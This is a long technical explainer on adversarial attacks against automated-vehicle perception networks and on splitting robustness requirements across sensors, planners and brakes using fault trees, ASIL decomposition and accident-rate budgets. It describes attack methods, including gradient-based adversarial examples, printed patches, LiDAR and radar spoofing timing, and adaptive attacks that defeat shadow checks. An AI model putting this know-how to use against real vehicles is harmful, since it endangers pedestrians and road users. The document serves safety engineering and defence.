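# Dividing adversarial robustness between a vehicle's perception networks and its other safeguards

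## How automated vehicles perceive and plan, and what an attacker can do

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers steer, accelerate and brake for some or all of a journey. SAE International, an engineering society, grades the automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). From Level 3 upward, the person in the driver's seat need not watch the road while the system is driving, so the computers must work out what is around the car without help. They do this mostly with deep neural networks, programs that learn from many labelled examples how to turn sensor readings into a list of objects and their positions. These networks make mistakes even when nobody is interfering with them, and people can also cause mistakes on purpose, sometimes with only a printed sticker.

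Some of those mistakes are missed detections, in which the system fails to report a real object in time to act on it. Others are phantom objects, which are either absent or not where the system reports them. A car may brake hard for a phantom object, even with traffic close behind. Engineers call this phantom braking. Vehicle-level goals are requirements on what the whole vehicle does, such as "do not hit a visible pedestrian" and "do not brake hard without cause." A safeguard is anything in the vehicle that can stop an attack from violating such a goal. Examples include a second kind of sensor, a map, a cautious planner, and the perception network's own robustness, meaning how well it keeps giving correct outputs on inputs an attacker has altered. An allocation divides a vehicle-level goal into requirements on separate safeguards. It is hard to get right because the attacker chooses which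 safeguards to attack.

### From sensor reading to brake command

A car is driving at 50 km/h along a city street when a pedestrian comes into view 60 m ahead. The car covers 13.9 m every second, so it will reach her in 4.3 seconds unless it slows down.

Three kinds of sensor usually pick her up. A camera records colour and texture but does not measure distance directly. At 60 m, a person 1.7 m tall stands only about 47 pixels high in an image 1,920 pixels wide that spans 60 degrees. LiDAR measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses. An echo from 60 m comes back after 400 nanoseconds, and if the beams lie 0.2 degrees apart vertically, about eight rows of them land on her. Radar does much the same with radio waves, and the frequency shift of its echo also gives the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. But its picture is coarse, and a person reflects far less than a metal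 car. *Achieving the Safety and Security of the End-to-End AV Pipeline* (Curran, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds ultrasonic sensors, satellite positioning and wireless receivers to the equipment a vehicle may carry.

A neural network then searches each camera image, and often each LiDAR sweep, for objects. It outputs boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score, and the software discards any box whose score falls below a threshold. Fusion combines the evidence from the different sensors into one description of the scene. Tracking links detections over time. At ten readings a second, the sensors get about 43 chances to detect the pedestrian before the car arrives. A typical tracker needs a few agreeing detections to confirm a new object, and then keeps tracking it even if the next few readings miss it. Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few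 seconds, in particular whether she will step off the kerb. Planning picks a path and a speed, and control turns them into steering and brake commands. Some newer vehicles use one large network trained to do several of these jobs together, which leaves fewer places to insert a check.

A correct detection is of little use if it comes too late. Curran and colleagues describe scheduling software that gives safety-critical tasks hard deadlines, which have catastrophic consequences if missed. An attacker can therefore try to delay a detection as well as make it wrong. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations in Autonomous* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) lists flickering lights as a way to slow perception and rates the risk as medium.

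### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a network get it wrong. Yan and Yin (2025) give the usual definition in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. The attacker starts with a clean input x and searches for a change, no larger than some limit ε, that produces a wrong output. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong output, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Making a network classify a litter bin as a pedestrian takes a targeted attack. To make the vehicle miss a real pedestrian, the attacker can use any output that the planner ignores.

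The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, shows why small changes suffice. For every pixel, the attacker computes whether making it slightly brighter or slightly darker would increase the network's error L, and then shifts all the pixels by ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

Each shift can be too small for a person to notice, but they all push the network's score in the same direction. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the total push would be ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which tends to grow with the number of pixels, and a camera image has millions. Real networks are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over short distances. Pavlitska and colleagues therefore suggest that the weakness may come from the networks' structure and not simply from poor training, in which case more data alone will not remove it. Projected gradient descent,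 which Yan and Yin call the de facto standard among such attacks, repeats the step many times and pulls the result back inside the budget each time.

An attacker on the road seldom controls every pixel. A sticker drastically changes a small part of the image, and it has to keep working as distance, angle and light change over those 4.3 seconds. Attackers therefore optimise one pattern over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. A network that withstands faint noise across the whole image may still fail against a patch, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which kind of change the testers allowed.

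### The attack channels

An attack channel is the physical or digital route an attacker takes to reach a safeguard. Curran and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter the scene in front of the car from attacks that put a false signal into the sensor.

Patches and camouflage alter the scene with printed patterns on a sign, a vehicle or clothing that cause a detector to miss or mislabel the object. The wearer of such clothing may have no hostile intent. Curran and colleagues warn that people may wear anti-surveillance garments to avoid the cameras of passing cars, and so increase the safety risk. An attacker can also project a pattern onto a sign or wall with light, which works like a patch but leaves no trace once switched off. Placed objects, such as a cardboard figure at the kerb or an object built so that a LiDAR detector overlooks it, mislead the sensors through their shape or position.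 Changes to the road surface can shift where the software places the lane.

In LiDAR spoofing, the attacker sends false signals directly into the sensor. To fake an obstacle 20 m ahead, the attacker fires laser pulses that reach the sensor 133 nanoseconds after its own pulse left, which is when a real echo from 20 m would arrive. Other pulses can suppress the echoes of a real object, so that it vanishes from the data. In radar spoofing, the attacker transmits a counterfeit radio echo whose delay sets the false distance and whose frequency shift sets the false speed. According to Curran and colleagues, researchers have also injected false signals into cameras with infrared light, sound and electromagnetic interference, but lasers had not proved effective at adding or removing chosen objects in a camera image.

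An attacker can send a vehicle false radio messages without a line of sight to any of its sensors. Some vehicles broadcast their position and speed, and newer designs also share the objects they have detected, so an attacker with a valid or stolen signing key can report a pedestrian who does not exist. A digital signature establishes who sent a message but not whether it is true.

### What the attacker knows

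With white-box access, the attacker has the network's structure and weights and can compute the gradients above directly. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and watch the outputs. Yan and Yin distinguish systems that return confidence scores, which the attacker can use to tell whether a change to the input is helping, from systems that return only a final label. An attacker with no access to the target can build the adversarial example on another network and rely on it to transfer. Keeping the weights secret is thus weak protection, and someone could also uncover them by buying one of the cars and taking it apart.

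An attacker who knows the perception network may not know the vehicle's other safeguards. An adaptive attacker knows the safeguards and designs the attack against them. An attack designed to defeat more than one safeguard at once is a joint attack. In LiDAR data, a solid object leaves an empty "shadow" behind it because it blocks the beams, and the shadow remains when an attacker erases the object. Some defences look for shadows that have no object in front of them. Curran and colleagues point out that an adaptive attacker may also cover the shadow with spoofed points. Designers who tested such a defence only against attackers unaware of the shadow check would overestimate how well it works.

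### A fooled detector and a dangerous car

An attack succeeds at the component level when it makes one part, usually the detector, give a wrong output. It has a system-level effect when the vehicle itself does something wrong, such as hitting the pedestrian or braking when nobody is there. Component-level success does not guarantee a system-level effect. Suppose a patch on the pedestrian's jacket hides her in the first 20 of the 43 readings, nearly half. The detector then finds her when the car is 32 m away, and on a dry road the car can still stop. If the patch hides her in the first 37, the car is less than 9 m away when the detector finds her, and it cannot stop in time.

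In 2024 Curran and colleagues complained that research on sensor attacks had no common measure of success. Some experimenters counted any misclassification, others counted evading a popular defence, and few tested whether the car did anything dangerous. Those who did rarely mapped the range of situations in which the danger arises. Among the exceptions is an attack Curran and colleagues describe, in which injected firmware altered sensor data in real time and caused emergency braking or collisions in Apollo 7.0, Baidu's open-source driving software, even when the software fused camera and LiDAR data. But an attacker who can already rewrite sensor data inside the vehicle is in a far stronger position than one who can only place printed patterns in its view. For cheap physical attacks like the latter, an engineer usually cannot use a reported 90 percent success rate to divide robustness requirements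 between perception and other safeguards, because the rate measures the effect on the detector rather than on the car's behaviour.

### Four standards, one attack

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) divides the engineering rules among several documents according to what goes wrong. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) opens the ISO 26262 series, which covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed camera chip or a software bug that drops a message. Engineers assign each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) based on its severity, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. Under certain conditions, they may split the ASIL between redundant parts. The series does not cover how well a system performs when nothing is broken, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, now in draft for the next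 edition, keeps that exclusion.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers the risk that remains when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough. For example, a camera and a network with no faults can still miss a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The standard explicitly excludes cybersecurity threats.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers deliberate interference. Developed jointly by ISO and SAE International, it sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from first concept to scrapping. The requirements concern processes and do not prescribe particular tools. The newest of the four documents, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers unsafe vehicle behaviour that stems from errors and inadequate outputs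 of AI elements, chiefly machine learning. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full International Standard. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and leaves the analysis of vehicle hazards to them.

These are the editions in force in December 2026, and ISO has plans to replace each of them:

- **ISO 26262:** the 2018 edition stands. ISO opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the third edition on 14 October 2026.
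- **ISO 21448:** the first edition, of 2022, stands. ISO has registered a second as a project, and its scope, in ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, still excludes cybersecurity threats.
- **ISO/SAE 21434:** the first edition, of 2021, stands. Krzeszewski (2025), in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, expected work on the second to start in 2026 and to take three years or more, with no change of scope.
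- **ISO/PAS 8800:** the first edition dates from December 2024, although Pavlitska and colleagues give the year as 2022. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and a preliminary project of March 2026, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, would begin a series of full International Standards.

None of these standards fully covers an adversarial pattern on the pedestrian's jacket. Every component works to specification, so nothing has malfunctioned as ISO 26262 defines it. The network has reached a performance limit, which ISO 21448 would cover if nobody had caused it deliberately. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate threats, but its subject is the vehicle's electronics, and this attacker has changed only the jacket. ISO/PAS 8800 covers weaknesses in trained networks, but engineers must turn to the other standards for the hazard analysis that determines how robust the network must be.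 ISO 26262 still applies to the radar and emergency brake that could save the pedestrian, because they are electronic systems that can malfunction.

Pavlitska and colleagues respond by running the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 and the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434 side by side on the same perception network, because the same sensitivity to small changes causes accidents and gives attackers an opening. In their worked example, a sticker makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road. They rate the impact high, the feasibility medium and the overall risk high, based on expert judgement rather than measurements. Their safety goal for attacks of this kind is a robust perception model, and their remedies for the sticker are physical robustness and adversarial training, which means training the network on attacked inputs. These measures all rely on the network, though neither analysis requires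 that. The harm in their example is a crash, which a radar could also prevent if it detects the vehicle despite the sticker and the planner acts on that detection when the camera network finds nothing.

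## Stating the two vehicle-level goals in measurable terms

"Do not hit pedestrians" and "do not brake for nothing" can't be tested as goals until they include figures for speed, distance and deceleration, and specify the road and weather conditions in which those figures hold. No car can avoid a person who steps out from behind a van two metres ahead, and every automated car sometimes slows a little for something that turns out to be harmless.

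### How late the car can detect the pedestrian

Once the software has confirmed the pedestrian as a real object, the car rolls on at its full speed v for a short delay t while the planner reacts and the brakes build up pressure. It then slows at a rate a. The stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 50 km/h, v is 13.9 m/s. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², which is firm braking on dry asphalt, the car covers 6.9 m before the brakes act and 16.1 m afterwards, or 23 m in total. The pedestrian comes into view at 60 m, so the car must confirm her within the next 37 m. It covers that distance in 2.7 s, enough for 26 frames at ten frames a second.

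The car loses at most a few tenths of a second of those 2.7 seconds if it misses one frame, even if the tracker has to start counting detections again, but a sustained miss can kill her. If the tracker needs three detections in a row to confirm an object and an attack hides her for the first 23 frames, the tracker confirms her on the 26th and the car stops with less than a metre to spare. If confirmation comes one frame later, the car hits her at 9 km/h. The impact speed is 31 km/h if confirmation is half a second late and 45 km/h if it is a full second late. It rises this steeply because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

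An average detection rate is therefore a poor way to state the requirement, because it doesn't show how the misses are distributed. A detector that finds pedestrians in 90 percent of frames is safe here if the misses are scattered, since losing two or three frames out of 26 does no harm. But a detector that finds nine pedestrians in every frame and never finds the tenth also has a 90 percent detection rate. A patch on a jacket concentrates the misses on one person in this way, while random noise tends to scatter them.

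The number of frames also depends heavily on the operating conditions:

| Conditions | Stopping distance | Distance left to confirm her | Frames at 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry, visible from 60 m | 23 m | 37 m | 26 |
| 30 km/h, dry, visible from 60 m | 10 m | 50 m | 60 |
| 60 km/h, dry, visible from 60 m | 31 m | 29 m | 17 |
| 50 km/h, wet (4 m/s²), visible from 60 m | 31 m | 29 m | 20 |
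| 50 km/h, dry, visible from 30 m | 23 m | 7 m | 5 |

An attack that hides the pedestrian for one second is harmless in the first four rows and causes a collision in the last. An engineer could write the first goal like this:

*In daylight, on a dry, level road and at up to 50 km/h, the car shall not touch a pedestrian in its path who has been in plain view from at least 60 m, even when an attacker uses any attack channel on an agreed list.*

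"In plain view" must be defined by lighting and line of sight. If it meant "detectable by the camera network", an attack that hid the pedestrian from the network would also exclude her from the goal, and the car could hit her without violating it. The list of attack channels is necessary because no perception requirement can protect her from someone who already controls the brakes.

### A limit on unjustified braking

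The main hazard of phantom braking is a rear-end collision. Suppose another car follows at 50 km/h with a one-second gap (13.9 m), and its driver takes 1.5 s to react. If the automated car brakes to a standstill at 6 m/s² for a phantom object, the follower hits it at a relative speed of about 32 km/h, even though both cars brake equally hard.

Brief braking is much less dangerous. If the following driver copies the braking after a reaction time r, the gap shrinks by r times the speed that the automated car loses. In this example, the follower avoids a collision if the automated car loses no more than 33 km/h. A sensible limit is well below that, to leave a margin for distracted drivers. With a limit of 15 km/h, even a driver who takes three seconds to react can avoid a collision. If the follower is a lorry that reacts in 1.5 s but can brake at only 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by about 7 m.

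The goal also needs a threshold for what counts as braking. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, puts the onset of automatic braking at a deceleration of 0.15 g, or about 1.5 m/s², in its text of the US emergency braking rule. With that threshold, the second goal could read:

*On the same roads and at the same speeds, with nothing in the car's path or about to enter it, no episode of automatic braking above 0.15 g shall take more than 15 km/h off the car's speed, even when an attacker uses any attack channel on the list.*

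For ordinary errors, a manufacturer might also set a maximum rate of violations per kilometre driven. That rate means little under attack, because an attacker who finds a phantom object that works can reuse it on every passing car of that model.

Violating the second goal takes a shorter attack than violating the first. If the planner brakes at 6 m/s² for as long as a phantom object remains confirmed, the car loses 15 km/h in 0.7 s. Including the three frames needed for confirmation, the attacker needs about one second of false data to violate the second goal, whereas a continuous attack on the first must hide the pedestrian for 2.4 s. The phantom attack is even easier if the planner brakes on weaker evidence.

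### The US braking rule

A single US rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, limits both errors. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued it in 2024. According to the Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), it requires all new light vehicles to have forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the systems must intervene at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and 45 mph (72 km/h) for a pedestrian. The final rule, published on GovInfo, sets a "no-contact" requirement for pedestrians, so a vehicle that slows down but still hits the test dummy fails. The dummy may cross the road, stand in it or walk along it, according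 to *FMVSS 127 AEB Testing Overview*, a guide from the test equipment maker 4activeSystems.

The rule also has two false-activation tests. In one, the car drives over a steel trench plate, which road crews use to cover holes. The plate can return a strong radar echo although a car can safely cross it. In the other, the car passes between two parked vehicles that are outside its path. The rule assesses false activation by "peak additional deceleration", the braking that the system adds to any by the driver. These tests are useful checks against known causes of false alarms, but they are a poor guide to behaviour under attack because an attacker can use something else to trigger the brakes.

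No manufacturer has to comply yet. Major carmakers have until 1 September 2029, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed extending that to 1 September 2031. Smaller manufacturers would have until 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after publication, and NHTSA has asked for data on false-positive braking and the dangers of unexpected braking.

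Perez quotes Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, which called the extension "an unnecessary delay". The carmakers' trade association had objected to the rule itself, arguing that the required systems would cause more rear-end collisions, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. A court challenge to the rule went on hold in February 2025, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

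### Phantom braking on the road

NHTSA's defect investigations, none of which involved an attack, show how much harm unjustified braking does on ordinary roads.

The largest set of reports concerned Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y of 2021 and 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation in February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. By then it covered 695,000 cars, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). NHTSA had received 1,182 complaints directly and counted about 25,900 reports in all, roughly one for every 27 cars, with most coming from Tesla's own files. The agency identified no collisions. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) over one to three seconds at highway speed, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's data matched the timing of the company's switch in mid-2021 from fusing radar and camera data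 to using cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard" but added that closing the case did not mean that no defect existed.

Most of those episodes would break a 15 km/h limit, yet nobody crashed, partly because of the following distance. At 110 km/h, a one-second gap is about 31 m. If the car ahead loses 32 km/h, a follower who reacts in 1.5 s uses only 13 m of that gap. A manufacturer could therefore allow a larger loss of speed on a motorway than in a city. The Tesla drivers also usually overrode the braking by pressing the accelerator. At Level 3 or above, there may be no attentive driver to do this, and the same error could last longer.

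Emergency braking systems have a worse record than Tesla's cruise control. NHTSA began investigating Honda's CR-V and Accord in February 2022, with 278 complaints and six reported crashes (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2022). By April 2024, when it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints itself and counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents across all sources. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* put total complaints at 2,876. Honda had suggested that some customers did not understand the system's limits, but in July 2026 American Honda told dealers in its *Product Update* (2026) that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in many of these models, and supplied new software.

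Daimler's heavy trucks had fewer reports, but a larger share of them involved crashes. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) covers an estimated 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks and 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash and one a death. Daimler said the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only 5 mph. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in October 2025. It found that trucks of the same models with a different supplier's braking system had a significantly lower claim rate, which suggests that the system's design matters as well as the surrounding traffic.

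About 7 percent of the Daimler reports involved a crash, compared with under 2 percent for the Honda models and none for Tesla. These are not crash rates, since drivers who crash are more likely to complain than drivers who were only frightened. The reports do show that rear-end collisions are a practical objection to cautious braking, but not how easily an attacker could trigger the same behaviour.

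### Using simulation to find the errors that matter

The 26-frame calculation covers one pedestrian and one kind of error. A real perception system can also put her in the wrong place, misjudge her speed or report her as a cyclist, and it can make such errors about dozens of objects at once. *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, by Singh, Hari and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA, proposes using simulation to work out which of these errors a car can tolerate.

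The method starts with a scenario that the car handles safely when it perceives everything correctly. At every time step, the simulator adds an error to the true positions and speeds of the surrounding objects and passes the result to the planner. The planner acts on these false values, the car moves accordingly, and the next step begins from its new position. The test is closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions change what it senses next. A run is safe if the car never comes within a set distance of another object. After many runs, the engineer can draw a boundary around the sequences of errors that result in safe runs, and that boundary becomes the requirement on perception.

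In the running example, suppose the only possible error is to miss the pedestrian in a given frame. The 26 frames then allow 2²⁶, or about 67 million, patterns of hits and misses. Singh and colleagues suggest a simplified simulator that models only motion and takes a few milliseconds per run, so one processor could test every pattern in a few days. Adding errors in position and speed makes a full search impossible, so they propose leaving out physically absurd errors, ignoring objects that could not collide with the car, and using gradients to search for the boundary between safe and unsafe runs.

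The result of a perception error also depends on the planner. Suppose the software places the pedestrian 5 m farther away than she is. If the planner brakes as soon as the tracker confirms her at 50 m, the error does no harm. If it waits until the last moment, the car starts its stopping sequence 18 m from her instead of 23 m and hits her at 28 km/h. Misclassifying her as a cyclist may change nothing if the planner brakes for both pedestrians and cyclists. Whenever engineers change the planner, they have to derive the perception requirements again.

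Singh and colleagues designed the method for ordinary inaccuracies, so it needs changes before it can support a requirement on attacks. Random sampling can miss a rare sequence that an attacker would choose deliberately, so the method has to search for the worst case. The second goal needs its own pass criterion, since a car can lose far more than 15 km/h for a phantom object without coming close to anything. The simulated traffic also needs realistic reaction times. Singh and colleagues let other vehicles follow the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for how drivers keep their distance. Its basic form has no reaction delay, so a simulated follower may avoid a rear-end collision that a human driver would not.

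The fast simulator skips the sensors and the perception network. It can show that hiding the pedestrian for 24 frames leads to a collision, but engineers still need tests with real patches, lasers and radio messages to find out whether an attacker can hide her for that long.

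## Splitting a vehicle-level goal into requirements on its parts

No single team can ensure that a car does not hit a pedestrian, because the camera supplier, the tracker's programmers and the brake engineers each control only part of the outcome. Each team therefore needs its own requirement. Engineers often derive these requirements from a fault tree.

### Fault trees for the two goals

A fault tree starts with the event to avoid and works back through its causes. An OR gate means that any one cause is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means that all of the causes must occur together. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that produces the event but would not if any one of them were removed.

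Schönemann, Winner and colleagues, in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*, used this method for a car that parks itself in a garage. They put an OR gate at the top because an error in sensing, planning or acting can lead to a collision with a person. Some of the resulting requirements are numerical, such as a forward detection range of 27.5 m for a car driving at up to 30 km/h. For missed detections and phantom objects, the paper specifies only that the permitted rates depend on the safety level.

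Suppose the car in the running example has a camera channel and a LiDAR channel, each with its own detector and tracker, and brakes if either one confirms an object in its path. The tree for the pedestrian looks like this:

- The car hits the visible pedestrian if **any** of these happens:
  - the channels fail to report her in time, which requires **both** of these:
    - the camera channel misses her
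    - the LiDAR channel misses her
  - the planner does not brake for a confirmed pedestrian
  - the brakes do not deliver the deceleration that the planner commands

The tree for phantom braking has the same parts but a different shape:

- The car loses more than 15 km/h with nothing in its path if **any** of these happens:
  - the camera channel reports a phantom object for too long
  - the LiDAR channel reports a phantom object for too long
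  - the planner brakes for an object that is no threat
  - the brakes act without a command

The LiDAR channel sits under an AND gate in the first tree, so it protects the pedestrian if the camera misses her. In the second tree it sits under an OR gate, so an attacker can make the car brake by fooling the LiDAR alone. If the car braked only when both channels agreed, the gates would swap, and an attacker would have to fool both channels to cause phantom braking but only one to hide the pedestrian.

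A common compromise is to use three channels and brake when two agree. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety method behind BMW's first Level 3 system and explain this vote with a simple example. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. Allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as p₁ = 1/1002, p₂ = 2/1002 and p₃ = 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same person is

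p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the whole vehicle without examining its parts would take about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

The next table compares the possible rules for three channels. Its percentages hold if each channel has a 1 percent chance of missing a pedestrian and a 1 percent chance of reporting a phantom object, and if the channels share no causes of failure.

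| The car brakes when | Chance of a miss | Chance of a phantom | Channels to fool to hide her | Channels to fool for a phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| any one channel reports an object | 0.0001% | 3% | 3 | 1 |
| two channels agree | 0.03% | 0.03% | 2 | 2 |
| all three agree | 3% | 0.0001% | 1 | 3 |

If the car brakes when k of n channels agree, an attacker must fool n − k + 1 channels to hide the pedestrian and k channels to create a phantom object. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so changing the voting rule only moves protection from one goal to the other, and more protection for both requires adding channels. The percentages describe accidental failures, so the last two columns are the safer guide against an attacker. Even those columns overstate the protection if one attack can fool several channels, which the independence analysis in the next section covers.

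### Safety integrity levels and the permitted splits

Engineers set the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of a vehicle-level goal by grading severity from S0 to S3, frequency from E1 to E4 and difficulty of control from C0 to C3. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the table that converts these grades into a level. When no grade is zero, the level depends on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Any lower sum gives QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality control is enough.

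Hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h can be fatal (S3), and at Level 3 or above there may be no one watching the road who could prevent it (C3). The goal is then ASIL D if engineers put the situation in the highest exposure class, or ASIL C if they put it one class lower. Abbaspour and colleagues give ASIL C for some kinds of unintended braking.

A higher level demands more rigorous development. For example, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) reproduces a table of error-handling methods for software in which independent parallel redundancy is "recommended" at ASIL C and "highly recommended" at ASIL D. This rigour costs money, so the standard lets engineers split a requirement between redundant parts and develop each part to a lower level. The practice is called ASIL decomposition. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2011) sets out the permitted splits, with the original level in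 brackets:

| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |

The second edition replaced that text in 2018, but *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) still lists the same splits between parts with A to D ratings. In *A study of automatic allocation of automotive safety requirements in two modes*, Parker, Godof and colleagues (2018) express these splits as sums. They count QM as 0, A as 1, B as 2, C as 3 and D as 4, and the levels in each minimal cut set must add up to at least the level of the hazard. They also assign rough development costs of 10, 20, 40 and 50 to levels A to D, so two parts at B cost 40, compared with 50 for one part at D. Finding the cheapest valid allocation is harder in a real system, because one part belongs to many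 cut sets. A brake-by-wire system with six hazards had 11,573 cut sets, so Parker and colleagues used software for the search.

An ASIL grades how carefully people specify, build and check a part. It is not a probability on a logarithmic scale, so these sums do not mean that multiplying the failure probabilities of two B-rated parts gives that of one D-rated part. Two carefully built networks can still fail on the same input, and even ASIL D development does not determine how often a printed patch fools a detector. ISO 26262 does use failure probabilities for random hardware faults, but decomposition leaves those targets unchanged.

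An example from Werling and colleagues shows how much the two scales can differ. The car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must then avoid the stopped vehicle. They assume that this happens once every 50 hours, that failing to react always causes a collision, and that one collision in ten is fatal. To keep deaths from this cause below one per billion hours, the car may fail to react in only 5 in 10 million encounters. Yet the situation is rare enough to fall in class E2, so the requirement gets only ASIL B.

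Decomposition also has conditions that perception systems struggle to meet. The parts must be sufficiently independent, and each must fulfil the original requirement on its own. Werling and colleagues conclude that their radar, camera and LiDAR channels fail the second condition because each sometimes misses an object, so they keep every channel at the original level despite the two-out-of-three vote. According to ISO, the component that selects between channels generally cannot take a lower level either. If switching a part off does not prevent the hazard, engineers must also show that the redundant parts remain available. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes a faulty function can switch off, but an automated vehicle has to keep driving safely.

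An allocation that looks economical for one goal also needs checking against the other goal's fault tree before anyone signs a contract with a supplier. Suppose engineers could justify splitting the pedestrian goal, at ASIL D, into B(D) for the camera channel and B(D) for the LiDAR channel. If either channel can trigger the brakes on its own, neither can stop the other from braking for a phantom object, so both inherit the full level of the phantom-braking goal. If that level is C, and a shared channel takes the higher of its two levels, both must meet C. On Parker and colleagues' scale, the pair then costs 80 instead of 40, which is more than a single channel at D.

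### From an accident rate to a limit on missed detections

A fault tree shows which failures matter but not how rare each must be. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives numerical limits on perception errors from an acceptable accident rate. ("SOTIF" stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the subject of ISO 21448.) The paper considers ordinary errors on motorways, not attacks.

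They start with 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, or about one every 1.5 million hours, a figure from US accident statistics. They then express the accident rate λ as a sum over every kind of error:

λ = Σ P(error) × P(dangerous situation | error) × P(no control | dangerous situation) × P(harm | no control)

The vertical bar means "given". A missed car adds to the accident rate only if it is close enough to matter, nobody avoids the collision, and the collision causes harm of the kind included in λ. Yu and colleagues assume that errors in planning and braking are negligible, which leaves the whole allowance for perception.

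They also need a model of the planner. From recordings of 53,761 vehicles in China, they extracted 334 relevant cases in which another car cut in, and simulated three driving models in them. One model crashed in three cases. The other two never did, and Yu and colleagues chose one of these, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), because it applies more widely. RSS defines the minimum safe distance behind another car as

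d = v_r·ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the reaction time, a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time, and b is the braking deceleration of both cars. With ρ = 0.75 s, a = 3 m/s² and b = 6 m/s², a car at 130 km/h needs a gap of 109.4 m behind a car at 80 km/h.

Next, Yu and colleagues set limits on errors in position and speed. They make the car in front look farther away than it is, simulate hard braking and record the difference in speed at impact. If the largest acceptable difference is 50 km/h, the position error may be up to 17 m and the speed error up to about 10 km/h. These limits suit motorway crashes between cars, whose occupants are protected. In the running example, suppose the planner starts to react when the pedestrian appears to be 23 m away. With a 17 m error, she would actually be 6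 m away, and the car would hit her at 50 km/h before the brakes acted.

For missed detections, they divide the road ahead into bands 25 m deep. With the terms for control and harm fixed, the formula becomes

λ′ = Σ pᵢ·eᵢ

where pᵢ is the permitted rate of misses in band i and eᵢ is the share of recorded situations in which a miss in that band leads to a collision. Many combinations of pᵢ satisfy this equation. Yu and colleagues choose the one that needs the least testing, using the fact that it takes ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p) trials without a failure to demonstrate a failure probability p with confidence C. For misses lasting one second, some of the resulting limits are:

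| Distance ahead | Permitted misses per hour | About one miss every |
|---|---|---|
| 0–25 m | 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 197,000 hours |
| 25–50 m | 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |
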